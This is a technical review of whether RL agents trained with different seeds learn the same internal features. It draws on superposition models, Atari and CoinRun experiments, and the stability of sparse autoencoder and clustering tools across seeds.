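With its current features, each agent earns more on the road it already takes. The low-road agent would earn 0.5 more if it switched to the high road and then relearned its features, but until it relearns them, it earns 0.5 less each time it tries the high road.

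Occasional visits to the high road don't solve the problem. If p is the probability of taking it, training minimises

L = p · g(enemy, saw) + g(enemy, coin) + (1 − p) · g(saw, coin)

where g is the squared overlap c² for each pair. The overlap of enemy and saw counts only in proportion to p. Shi and colleagues prove that merging these two features completely remains the best solution until p reaches (3 − √5)/2, or about 38%. With a bonus of 0.5, their formulas put the dividing point at about 44%. An agent that starts below it drifts towards never taking the high road, and one that starts above it drifts towards always taking it.

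The two resulting agents differ in the features themselves, not only in how they are arranged. On test frames drawn equally from both roads, a linear readout recovers the enemy's value perfectly from the high-road agent but explains only 60% of its variance from the low-road agent. For the coin, the results are reversed. A regression from either agent's two dimensions to the other's explains 70% of the variance. Each agent can distinguish something the other can't, and no reordering or weighted combination of the other's channels would recover it.

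The trap can occur even if every feature is equally common on both roads, because only the combinations matter. It also remains if the network learns separate weights for reading the features back, since no weights can split a sum into its two parts. These separate weights reduce the loss caused by the confusion, so a smaller bonus is enough to draw the agent to the high road. But in the model, traps exist only if there are more features than dimensions.

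### Agents started toward different actions

Shi and colleagues then tested the three-feature task with neural networks trained by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used actor-critic algorithm. These agents received eight numbers instead of an image: noisy versions of the three features and five irrelevant inputs. A fixed projection limited the representation to either 2 or 64 dimensions. The bonus for the high road was 0.15, and every agent had to take each road at least 5% of the time. The researchers gave half of the agents a strong initial preference for the low road and half a strong preference for the high road, with 100 seeds in each group:

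| Dimensions | Initial probability of the high road | Runs that ended mostly on the low road | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 96 of 100 | −0.251 |
| 2 | 86% | 0 of 100 | −0.121 |
| 64 | 9.5% | 0 of 100 | −0.026 |
| 64 | 86% | 0 of 100 | −0.028 |

Interference was measured by how much a change in one feature's input altered the agent's report of another feature. In all 96 of the two-dimensional runs that stayed on the low road, enemy and saw interfered with each other more than saw and coin did. In all 100 runs that started toward the high road, saw and coin interfered more. So agents with the same architecture, task and algorithm learned different features because they started with different habits.

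Shi and colleagues, in their work on alignment criteria, conclude from this experiment that agreement between agents with different seeds can depend on the policies the runs reach. The big difference here came from a preference that the researchers set on purpose, and the seeds themselves had little effect. Among the two-dimensional agents that started toward the low road, about 92% of pairs ended on the same road, as did all pairs among those that started toward the high road.

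It is unclear whether ordinary seeds would produce starting preferences that differ enough. In the simple model, a bonus of 0.15 puts the dividing point at about 48%. An agent that starts by choosing evenly is just above that point and should end on the better road, unless bad luck early in training pushes it below. Some training software does produce strong preferences by accident. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026), an Atari study, found that one package's default settings gave such large initial outputs that the agents' choices lost nearly all their randomness within 500,000 steps. This didn't happen with smaller initial weights in the output layer.

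Another experiment by Shi and colleagues began with a much smaller difference. It used four features in two dimensions and, instead of a neural policy, a simple rule that raises the probability of choosing whichever road earns the agent more reward. The researchers first fitted the features to fixed data in which either 40% or 60% of the observations came from the better road. Every feature appeared equally often in both sets. All agents then started with an even choice between the roads and collected their own data. All 16 agents from the 40% group ended with about a 5% probability of choosing the better road, the lowest the rule allowed, and all 16 from the 60% group ended at about 95%. Each group combined four random datasets with four random sets of initial weights. A moderate difference in early experience therefore decided the outcome, and the initial weights had no effect on it.

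One objection is that two dimensions are very few. With 64 dimensions, every PPO run escaped the trap and interference was small. The third layer of the small CoinRun network has 32 channels, but nobody has counted how many features the game requires, so we don't know whether 32 is too few. The CoinRun agent's coin channel also encodes speed, but this seems harmless.

Shi and colleagues also tested larger tasks, including Crafter, a survival game that the agent plays from 64 by 64 pixel images. Giving rare experiences more weight in training raised the mean score there from 7.83 to 8.43 over three pairs of runs. They point out that such gains don't show that superposition was the cause, and they leave the search for harmful superposition in trained agents to future work. So far, the trap has been shown to be possible in small models but has not been confirmed in a full-size agent that plays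 from images.

### Pong with filters that never learn

If a game determined an agent's filters, an agent with the wrong filters should play badly. Norton, an independent researcher, tested this with the standard Atari network, which has three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 filters. He fixed the filters at random values, different for each seed, and trained only the dense layers, which take the last convolutional layer's 3,136 outputs as input.

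In Pong, scores range from −21 to +21. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, the training program sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, at a rate that rose to as much as a quarter of the time. Three runs with random filters scored +14.1, +18.4 and +18.7. Three runs with trained filters and the same settings scored +14.4, +20.5 and +20.6. In a version without repeated actions, five other runs with random filters ended between +16 and +20.

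The gap was larger in Breakout. Without repeated actions, three sets of random filters scored 221, 303 and 351, and a single run with trained filters scored 388. With repeated actions, the trained filters scored 298, and three runs that had trained under these conditions with the same set of random filters scored between 49 and 63.

The successful runs were also selected from a larger group. In the software that produced these scores, only about 3 of 20 sets of random filters passed an early screening for the version of Pong with repeated actions. In a different training package, about a quarter of the sets learned at all, and those still lost most of their points. Success did not depend on the filters alone. When Norton changed how that package set the initial output weights, a quarter of the sets again learned, but none of them had learned before. Trained filters did not guarantee success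 either, since only 2 of 14 runs with them reached expert play in the first software.

These results show that Pong doesn't require any particular filters, since several random sets that share only the distribution they came from support nearly expert play. Norton's Pong results therefore strongly support the argument that many sets of features earn the same reward. The Breakout scores suggest that the argument is weaker for harder games, although there is only one run with trained filters to compare against.

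But even if many kinds of filters work for a game, ordinary training could still reliably turn different random filters into the same useful ones. Norton did not compare trained filters between seeds, so his study doesn't show whether this happens.

His agents may also have the same concepts in a later layer. A wide set of random filters preserves most of the information about where the ball and paddles are, and the first dense layer can recover it with suitable weights. The three Pong agents with random filters used 5, 7 and 11 of that layer's 64 units. Switching off these active units reduced every agent's score to −21, so the units carried everything the agent needed. The different counts don't prove that the agents represented different things, because one agent could spread across several units what another holds in one.

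Norton examined the roles of such units in a single agent, which had only three. Two of them mainly distinguished between actions, and the third mainly tracked the value estimate. Without the third, the agent's score fell from +19.4 to +7.4. It is unknown whether the units in other runs have the same roles.

His measurements during training bear on the claim that early differences persist. In the three Pong agents, the number of active units settled within 15 to 30 million steps and hardly changed over the next 1.5 billion, although the score only became positive 35 to 105 million steps after the number settled. Similarly, in one Breakout agent with trained filters, 47 of the 61 units active at either 10 million or 2 billion steps were active at both. An early accident could therefore decide which units an agent uses for the rest of training. But these figures only show which units are active,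 and a unit can stay active while what it responds to changes.

### Scores and behaviour across Atari runs

Two older Atari studies compare the results of different runs of the same algorithm, but not the features those runs learned. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained agents with three algorithms on five games, with ten seeds per combination, and had each agent play 100 games.

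Clary and colleagues found that in one combination of game and algorithm, all ten seeds had similar distributions of scores, so the apparent differences between agents came from playing too few games. In Space Invaders, the combined scores of the ten agents formed two clusters. In Q*bert, the scores of individual agents trained with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, also formed two clusters. The average score of 2,425 fell between the clusters, where almost no games ended. They conclude that researchers should report the whole distribution for each seed. Studies of simulated robots have found a stronger effect. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), changing only the seed in one experiment produced learning curves that didn't overlap.

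Scores alone don't establish whether two agents learned the same features. An agent that reacts slightly too late can score differently from one with identical features, and agents with different features can score the same, as the Pong results show. Two clusters of scores would therefore fit the idea that runs settle into one of two ways of playing, each with its own features, but would not establish it.

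In the Atari collection of Such and colleagues, all three A2C runs on Seaquest learned the same poor strategy despite their different seeds. The player's submarine has to surface regularly for oxygen, but these agents dive to the bottom and shoot fish until the oxygen runs out. The researchers also found that first-layer filters often had some spatial structure in games that an algorithm learned to play. In Venture, where A2C failed to learn, the filters looked closer to random in every run, though this is a similarity in general appearance rather than a match between individual filters.

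The three Seaquest runs would make a good test of the two arguments for this view. The agents behave alike, so they train on similar frames, at least once they have settled on the strategy. If regression still can't predict one run's channels from another's, different experience is an unlikely cause, and it is more likely that many sets of features work equally well.

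## Whether varied training levels make features agree between runs

The three views disagree about how much the learned features can vary with the seed, and that may depend on the training levels. An agent trained on 100 fixed levels can memorise each one. It might recognise one level by a shape in the background and another by the outline of a hill, and a second run could use different shapes and hills. An agent that rarely sees the same level twice can't rely on memory, so it has to detect saws, gaps and enemies wherever they appear. There may be only a few good ways to do that, in which case two runs should agree more closely when their training levels are more varied.

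This argument is an inference from an idea about a different property, interpretability, which comes from the researchers who trained the five-layer CoinRun agent.

### The diversity hypothesis

Their hypothesis is that a network will usually develop features people can interpret at a given level of abstraction "if and only if the training distribution is diverse ..." at that level. Colour patterns are at a low level of abstraction, objects in the middle, and combinations of objects at a high one. CoinRun's generator varies only the layout of objects, and the researchers found readable features only for objects. The layers before the third seemed to have memorised the game's few colour patterns, and the later ones mixed objects in ways that were hard to decipher.

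The argument for the "only if" half is that people can make sense of a feature only if it is fairly general, and a network that trains on uniform levels gains nothing from general features. The researchers claim only that the "if" half holds very often in practice, because variety can't make a network learn something the task doesn't require. They consider the whole hypothesis "highly unproven".

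A feature is readable if a person can say what it detects. Two runs could both learn readable features that detect different things, so readability doesn't guarantee agreement. For varied levels to produce shared features, the game must also require the agent to detect a fixed set of objects, and training must favour one way of representing each object.

### Two runs at each of seven training sizes

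To test the hypothesis, the CoinRun researchers trained two networks at each of seven training-set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. They tested every network on 10,000 draws from its training levels and on 10,000 new levels. All 14 networks finished more than 99% of their training levels. The researchers used NMF to extract eight features from each network, and two of the researchers independently rated how interpretable the features were. A feature scored well if it consistently responded to the same objects and its effect on the critic's estimate made sense. For example, background objects should have no effect.

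| Training levels | New levels finished, run 1 / run 2 | Rater 1, run 1 / run 2 | Rater 2, run 1 / run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.81% / 64.13% | 52.5% / 15% | 8.75% / 3.75% |
| 300 | 66.95% / 67.64% | 22.5% / 13.75% | 8.75% / 6.25% |
| 1,000 | 74.93% / 73.46% | 11.25% / 15% | 10% / 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 89.87% / 90.36% | 45% / 23.75% | 26.25% / 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.53% / 97.44% | 90% / 53.75% | 56.25% / 72.5% |
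| 30,000 | 98.66% / 98.89% | 75% / 90% | 90% / 83.75% |
| 100,000 | 99.25% / 99.35% | 91.25% / 96.25% | 70% / 77.5% |

The researchers describe the ratings as percentages of interpretable features, but each feature probably received a score in tenths. The ratings move in steps of 1.25 points, whereas counting whole features out of eight would give steps of 12.5.

Averaged over both runs and both raters, the share was 20% at 100 levels, 14% at 1,000, 68% at 10,000 and 84% at 100,000. The rise is too large to come from a single rater or run. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, however, the average rating fell slightly even though the agents' success on new levels rose by 9 to 13 points.

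The ratings are too noisy to compare one run with another. At 10,000 levels, the first rater found run 1 far more interpretable than run 2, and the second rater found the opposite. Across all 14 networks, the two raters' scores for the same network differed by an average of 17 points, while a single rater's scores for two runs trained on the same number of levels differed by an average of only 14. The researchers also note that the raters could partly guess the number of levels, because the critic's estimate rises smoothly in agents that have memorised how long a level takes. They stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which may have exaggerated it, and they call the results "primarily illustrative".

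### Similar scores with different features

In each pair, the two runs had nearly equal success on new levels, and with 30,000 or more training levels most of their features were readable. This doesn't show that they learned the same features. If seven of eight features are readable in both runs, the two sets of seven could be identical, or they could have nothing in common if the game has at least 14 things to detect. Low readability ratings wouldn't show that the features differ, because two runs could share a feature that nobody can name.

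Even features with identical labels could differ between runs, because the researchers labelled features from the frames that activated them most, and such frames can mislead. In the main CoinRun agent, every example frame for the "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" direction contained a saw, but on ordinary frames the direction often responded to platforms with no saw nearby. A second run might have a true saw detector with the same example frames.

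Success on new levels is also weaker evidence of general features than it seems. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on how much worse an agent can do on new levels than on its training levels:

gap ≤ √( 2D² · I(Z;L) / |L| )

Here |L| is the number of training levels, and no return exceeds D/2 in absolute value. The mutual information I(Z;L) measures how much the actor's features reveal about which training level the agent is in. Its maximum is ln|L|, reached when the features identify every level perfectly. If CoinRun returns lie between 0 and 1, D is 2, and the gap can be as large as 0.61 with 100 levels but no larger than 0.03 with 100,000. So with 100,000 levels the gap must be small even if the features identify individual levels, and the two runs could still recognise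 particular levels by different cues despite their near-perfect test scores.

Garcin and colleagues also compared agents whose actor and critic share features with agents that use a separate network for each. In PPO agents trained on Procgen, separation lowered the level information in the actor's features by 20% and raised it in the critic's by 35%. This compares designs rather than seeds, but it matters for the CoinRun ratings because that agent's actor and critic share all their layers, and the researchers selected features by their effect on the critic's estimate. They may therefore have selected the part of the network most prone to memorising. Features selected by their effect on the actions might agree better between runs.

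### Classifiers that memorise and classifiers that generalise

The closest direct test of the argument used image classifiers. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained five networks on small photographs with correct labels and another five on the same photographs with shuffled labels. The second five all received the same shuffled labels, which they could only memorise because the labels followed no rule. Both groups learned their training data almost perfectly.

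Morcos and colleagues compared the networks with canonical correlation analysis. It finds the weighted combination of one network's channels and the weighted combination of the other's that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on. Their distance is

d = 1 − Σ α_i ρ_i

where ρ_i is the correlation of the i-th pair and the weight α_i reflects how much of the layer's activity that pair accounts for. In the early layers, networks in both groups were equally similar to one another. In later layers, the networks that had learned the correct labels were much more alike than those that had memorised. A memorising network was no closer to another memorising network than to one trained on the correct labels.

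This result matches the argument's prediction and comes from comparing several runs. However, the distance between the generalising networks in later layers was still well above zero, which the researchers take as a sign that the networks' solutions were quite diverse. Canonical correlation also ignores any invertible mixing of channels, so the networks could agree by this measure even if every concept had its own channel in one network and shared channels with other concepts in another.

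Shuffled labels are also a more extreme condition than a small set of levels, because an agent can still learn some of the game's rules from a hundred CoinRun levels. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure*, Keshari (2026) found that choosing actions at random scored an average of 3.28 points out of 10 on new CoinRun levels, which means reaching the coin in about a third of them. The agents trained on 100 levels did about twice as well, though the comparison is rough because Keshari used the Procgen version of the game. These agents had probably memorised some things and learned others that carry over to new levels, and the things that carry over could already be similar between runs.

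Training on few levels also doesn't produce memorisation straight away. Keshari trained six CoinRun agents (two network designs with three seeds each) on 200 levels for 8 million steps. The agents averaged 5.74 points on those levels and 5.72 on new ones. In Heist, agents with three times as much training scored 6.94 instead of 4.42 on their training levels, but scored almost no higher on new ones. A fair test of level variety should therefore compare agents that have trained for equally long or reached the same success on their training levels.

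### What the levels don't vary

Varied training levels can make runs agree on which feature to use only if the levels separate the candidate features. Every CoinRun level ends with the coin beside the long wall, so a network can rely on the coin, the wall or both, whether it trains on a hundred levels or a million. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) found that a trained CoinRun agent heads for the end of the level rather than the coin. They tested the published agent on a version without the speed squares it had trained with, so its behaviour may partly reflect their absence.

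In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) studied semantic clustering, a network's grouping of game situations by meaning. They trained PPO agents on four Procgen games with no limit on the number of levels. They added a small network that maps the agent's features for each frame to a point in a plane, keeping similar frames close together, and assigns the point to the nearest of eight cluster centres. The agent receives the cluster number as an extra input.

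Training on unlimited levels did not make the agents' clusters in Ninja and Jumper depend on the object that earns the reward. In Ninja, a platform game in which the agent must reach a mushroom at the far right, one cluster contained the final approach to the mushroom. Frames entered this cluster when the right-hand wall came into view, whether or not the mushroom was visible. In one episode, the agent moved back and forth on a ledge near the wall for a long time with no mushroom in view, and every frame stayed in the cluster. In Jumper, a radar in the corner of the screen shows the direction and distance of a carrot. When Zhang and colleagues erased the carrot from a frame, the frame stayed in the same cluster.

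Fifteen people who watched clips from three of the games found the clusters readable. Their average agreement that each cluster showed one consistent skill was between 4.1 and 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. This fits the diversity hypothesis but doesn't test it, since Zhang and colleagues trained no agents on small sets of levels for comparison. The added module also pulls frames in the same cluster closer together during training, so it helped create the groups that people rated. The results also don't show agreement between training seeds. The paper's test of sensitivity to the random seed varies only the seed of the plotting method, for an agent that has already finished training. The paper shows results from three training seeds only in its learning curves.

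Some kinds of extra variety can also make features harder to read when training is limited. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) describes agents that solve tile puzzles made from pictures. As the pool of training pictures grew, linear probes became worse at reading the tiles' positions from the agents' features, and success at the puzzle fell. Agents with lower probe accuracy also needed more training to reach 80% success (correlation −0.81 between probe accuracy and steps needed). The new pictures probably made the puzzle harder to learn without changing what the agent had to know. This isn't a clear counterexample, because the CoinRun agents, unlike these, all mastered their training levels.

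The CoinRun researchers found a similar limit when they retrained their network on levels with randomly generated graphics. They hoped this would improve the results of a method that generates an image to activate a chosen channel, but the method still produced featureless clouds of colour. They suggest that variety may have to be judged by what the task requires.

### Matching the published pairs

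The CoinRun researchers published the weights of the networks trained on different numbers of levels and the interfaces for exploring them. A limited search found no later work that matched features between the two runs in each pair. The Heist study, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, calls replication in other games and architectures the most critical task for future work.

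The comparison would need no new training. A researcher could show both runs of a pair the same frames from levels that neither had trained on, pair their channels one to one as in *Convergent Learning*, and fit a regression from each run to the other. The three views predict different results for named objects such as saws and enemies:

| View | Single-channel match at 100,000 levels | Regression at 100,000 levels | Effect of more training levels |
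|---|---|---|---|
| Same concepts in other channels | close to 1 | close to 1 | both scores rise |
| Concepts divided or mixed | moderate | close to 1 | mainly the regression rises |
| Features of its own | low for some objects | low for the same objects | neither rises reliably |

The last column tests whether varied levels make features agree between runs. If the runs trained on 100 levels already agreed as well as those trained on 100,000, the shared features would have to come from the game's graphics or the architecture. Separating the coin from the wall would still require altered levels.

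How much two agents appear to agree could depend on which frames the researcher uses to compare them. In the classifier experiment, the memorising networks gave similar final outputs on their training images but not on new ones. Two CoinRun agents that had memorised the same 100 levels might likewise agree only on those levels, so the researcher should report scores for training levels and new levels separately.

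Timing can also inflate agreement. Keshari compared a single network's features on two unrelated sets of FruitBot frames, paired only by how far into the episode they came. The CKA was about 0.26, and shuffling one set lowered it to 0.04. Agents that have memorised the length of each level would be especially prone to this effect. A better baseline would pair each frame with one from another level at the same time step.

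CKA would be a poor substitute for these scores, because it can stay high even when one run is missing one concept, such as saws. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* removed the components of a layer one by one, starting with the smallest, and CKA hardly changed until only the largest were left.

The published networks include only one pair at each size, so they can't show how often runs agree. They could still refute a strong claim, such as that varied levels always lead to the same detectors, if regression failed to recover saws or enemies in a pair trained on 100,000 levels.

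## How much disagreement comes from the tool that finds the features

The CoinRun researchers rated features found by NMF, which starts from its own random numbers, as do sparse autoencoders and most clustering methods. Two analyses of one unchanged agent can therefore produce different lists of features. Part of the difference between the two CoinRun runs in each pair may have come from NMF, and part from disagreement between the raters.

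If the SAEs of two agents share only half of their features, that could support the view that each training run learns its own features. But two SAEs trained on a single agent might agree no better, so the result could also fit the view that agents learn the same concepts in different channels.

### Separating the agent's seed from the tool's seed

Besides the seed used to train the agent, the tool that finds the features has its own seed, which sets the initial weights of an SAE, the first cluster centres, or the first guess at the two tables in NMF. To separate the effects of the two seeds, a researcher can train several agents and analyse each one with several tool seeds, always using the same layer, frames and settings.

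With five agents and five tool seeds, there are 25 analyses. Fifty pairs of analyses come from the same agent and differ only in the tool's seed. Their average disagreement is the floor, meaning the amount that appears even when the agent stays the same. Another 250 pairs come from different agents, and only disagreement above the floor can be due to the agents. (They are still only five agents, however many pairs the analyses produce.)

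Using one tool seed for every agent doesn't remove the problem. Another group successfully matched SAE features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 language models, but Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that all those SAEs had started from the same seed, which probably helped them to agree. Two agents with independent initial weights, however, have their channels in different orders, so SAEs with identical starting weights would still have unrelated starting points, just as they would with different seeds.

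Matching, regression and CKA avoid the problem when researchers apply them directly to channels, because they give the same result every time on the same frames.

### How an SAE is trained and how two dictionaries are matched

An SAE's dictionary is its list of features. To build one for a convolutional layer, a researcher records the layer's activations on many frames. Each position on the map supplies a vector h with one number per channel. The SAE then computes

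z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z holds one activation for each feature in the dictionary, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h from those activations. There are usually many more features than channels. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². To keep most features inactive, older SAEs add a penalty on the size of z, while TopK SAEs keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero.

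Many dictionaries can reconstruct the activations about equally well, and training finds one near its starting point. In CoinRun, where the coin and the end wall appear together, one dictionary might use a single feature for both and another might use a separate feature for each.

Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one feature's direction and gives the amount that feature adds to each channel. To compare two dictionaries of the same agent, researchers compute the cosine similarity between their feature directions, which is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs the features, and a pair usually counts as a match if its similarity is at least 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also compare the rows of the encoder matrix W_enc, and they count a pair as a match only if both similarities are at least 0.7 and both matrices give the same pairing.

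Using this procedure on game agents requires two changes. First, the cut-off of 0.7 comes from layers with hundreds or thousands of dimensions and may be too low for 32 channels after ReLU. Two directions whose entries are the absolute values of normally distributed random numbers already have an average cosine similarity of about 0.64. Second, directions can't be compared across two agents because their channels are in different orders. Researchers must instead correlate the features' activations on the same frames and measure the floor with that same score.

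### Agreement falls as dictionaries grow

The best measurements of the floor come from language models and text-embedding models, which turn text into a list of numbers. None of them involves a game agent.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. They shared 42% of their features. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret.

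*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each feature in one SAE reappears in another. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, tested three dictionary sizes on one embedding model and trained one additional SAE with a different seed at each size. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used far fewer features, only 15, to sort the sentences in a language model's reasoning into types.

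| Study | Features in the dictionary | SAEs trained | Average share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | 15 | 5 | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | 512 | 2 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | 4,096 | 2 | 87.0% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | 96 | about 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | 32,768 | 2 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia | 32,768 | 2 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama | about 131,000 | 2 | 30% |

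The models and matching rules differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the largest of the three dictionaries also allowed 64 active features per text instead of 32, and Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active features lowers agreement. They also found that longer training raises agreement, but all the SAEs in this comparison trained for the same number of steps, which may have been too few for the largest.

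The number of matched features rose from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856, even though the share that matched fell. Peng and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model's activations consist of a fixed set of basic features, and that a small dictionary recovers the most common ones while a larger one adds rarer ones. In line with this, about 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary they trained.

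Rarity also matters in the GPT-2 experiment. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that nearly always returned were active on 0.44% of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes), compared with 0.18% for features that almost never returned. Removing the features that almost never returned did little damage to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many. By analogy, an SAE should find CoinRun's platforms reliably, but if an enemy appears in one frame in a thousand, the SAE might find it with one tool seed and miss it with another.

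An unmatched feature isn't necessarily missing from the other dictionary, which may represent it as a mix of other features. In the GPT-2 experiment, the unstable directions spanned nearly the same subspace in each SAE training run. The network stayed the same, so the differences in mixing came from the SAE.

Dictionary size can also make a whole concept seem to disappear. Peng and colleagues looked for a feature that detects words beginning with "a". In a dictionary of 512 features, the best one caught at least 88% of the words in each of four groups, such as those beginning with "ab" or "ap". At 2,048 features, the closest equivalent caught all the "ah" words but only 24% to 39% of the words in the other three groups, which now had separate features. At about 131,000 features, a general detector reappeared. Similarly, an agent may have an "enemy" feature even if its dictionary doesn't,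 because the dictionary may have split it into enemies moving left and enemies moving right.

### Clustering one Go agent three times

There is much less evidence from game agents. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) trained agents to play Go on a 7 by 7 board. A convolutional network turns each board position into 128 numbers, and K-means uses these to sort the positions into 64 clusters, which Pravetz calls concepts. K-means starts with 64 provisional centres, assigns each position to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its positions, and repeats the last two steps.

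Pravetz ran K-means with three seeds on the same recorded numbers, so any disagreement must come from the tool. He measured it with two scores. The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, considers every pair of positions and checks whether the two clusterings put them together:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that share a cluster in both clusterings, and E is the value of S expected by chance. M is the number of pairs that share a cluster within a single clustering, averaged over the two clusterings. Identical clusterings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

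Normalised mutual information, or NMI, measures how much knowing a position's cluster in one clustering reveals about its cluster in the other. In its usual form it is

NMI = 2 · I(U;V) / (H(U) + H(V))

where I(U;V) is the information that clusterings U and V share and H is the entropy of each, a measure of how evenly it spreads positions over clusters. This score is also 1 for identical clusterings and, with enough positions, close to 0 for unrelated ones.

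The average ARI was 0.214 and the average NMI was 0.587. Neither score depends on how the clusters are numbered, so renumbering can't explain the low ARI, although Pravetz concludes that the clusterings have much the same structure and that mainly their numbering is arbitrary. Suppose two clusterings agree perfectly on 16 broad kinds of position, but each divides every kind into four equal clusters independently of the other. The ARI is then 0.24 and the NMI 0.67, both close to the measured values. The Go clusterings could therefore agree on broad kinds of position but hardly at all on individual concepts.

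This affects cluster 16, the study's most striking concept. When Pravetz replaced an agent's moves in that cluster's positions with random ones, the agent's win rate fell from 100% to 51.8%. Another K-means seed might split these positions across several clusters, so someone looking for cluster 16 in a second agent might not find it, even if that agent were an exact copy of the first.

Pravetz also paired clusters between agents trained with three different algorithms by comparing the directions of the clusters' centres. Each agent produces 128 numbers in an arbitrary order, but Pravetz calls the centres directly comparable because the count is the same. The similarity after pairing was only 0.021 or 0.045 in the reported cases. A policy based on one agent's clusters won 68.8% of games when it received another agent's clusters matched by this pairing. With random pairings, it won 48.4% on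 average, with a range from 0% to 96%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

In the Atari game Breakout, K-means clustering lost information the agent needed to play well. The original agent earned 15.1 points per life, while a policy that received only the cluster numbers earned 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz attributes this to K-means grouping similar-looking frames that can require opposite moves, depending on where the ball is heading. Comparing two Breakout agents by these clusters would miss most of what makes them good at the game.

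### SAE seeds in robot policies

Two robotics studies tested how the tool's seed affects the features it finds in trained policies. These policies take camera images and a written instruction as input and output the robot's movements, and they are much larger than any CoinRun agent.

In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) trained SAEs with five seeds on the same stored activations. Their figure shows the five most stable features during one episode, ordered by how consistently they reappeared across seeds. The discussion of the figure gives no agreement score, so it's unclear what share of the features reappeared. The study's main SAEs have about 1,000 to 12,000 features, and even a very unstable SAE of that size could contain five stable ones.

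Measured agreement also depends on how researchers count dead features, which never become active. In this study, the share of dead features ranged from 0.1% to 94.0% across dictionaries. If researchers include dead features in the total, two dictionaries that are each 60% dead can match on at most 40% of their features, however well their working features agree.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) ranks features by how well their activity aligns with events in the robot's task. Between pairs of SAEs trained with different seeds, at most two of the top five features matched, and sometimes none did. This may understate the agreement between the full dictionaries, because a feature's match could have ranked sixth in the other SAE. General measures of SAE quality stayed stable across seeds, so they did not reveal the change in top features. A review,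 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), recommends reporting feature stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

### When a 50% match says little

Suppose two SAEs with 1,000 features each, trained on agent A with different seeds, match on 55% of their features, while an SAE trained on agent A and one trained on agent B match on 50%. If B were just a copy of A with its channels renumbered, the expected match would still be only 55%, so differences between the agents account for at most five percentage points of the disagreement. With only one pair of SAEs in each comparison, even those five points might be chance. If the two SAEs on agent A had matched on 95%, a 50% match between agents would be strong evidence that the agents had learned different features.

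The small gap doesn't prove that the agents are alike either. Suppose 400 of agent A's 1,000 features return in every new analysis, and each of the other 600 has a 25% chance of returning. On average, 550 features return, which gives the 55% match. The drop to 50% with agent B means 50 fewer matches. If all 50 are among the 400 stable features, agent B lacks an eighth of the features the tool reliably finds in agent A. If they are among the other 600, the drop may not reflect any difference between the agents. Researchers should therefore identify each agent's stable features first and then look for those in the other agent.

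Gerasimov and colleagues describe a way to build a more stable SAE dictionary. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features most likely to reappear, and used them to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, this SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. The method favours common features, so it would not help much with finding features for a rare enemy.

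Peng and colleagues matched features between two embedding models by their activations, using dictionaries of about 131,000 features, and found about 11,000 matches, or only about 8%. They report no test of dictionaries of that size trained with different seeds, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models rather than the dictionaries.

### One dictionary for both agents

Instead of matching two dictionaries, a researcher can train one on both agents. Both receive the same frame, which gives activations h_A and h_B, and a single set of features has to rebuild both:

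z = σ(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + b)

ĥ_A = D_A z + c_A and ĥ_B = D_B z + c_B

Each feature has one column in D_A and one in D_B. If its column in D_B is close to zero, only agent A uses the feature. If both columns are large, the feature counts as shared, and no matching is necessary. SAEs of this type are called crosscoders. Venhoff and colleagues mention that researchers have used them to compare language models before and after further training. A limited search found no crosscoder trained on two runs of a game agent.

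Training a shared dictionary also involves a random seed, and a dictionary trained with a different seed might classify different features as shared. Researchers would need to train several dictionaries with different seeds. They could also train one on an agent and a copy of that agent with its channels renumbered. The dictionary should then classify every feature as shared, so any it doesn't are errors of the tool.

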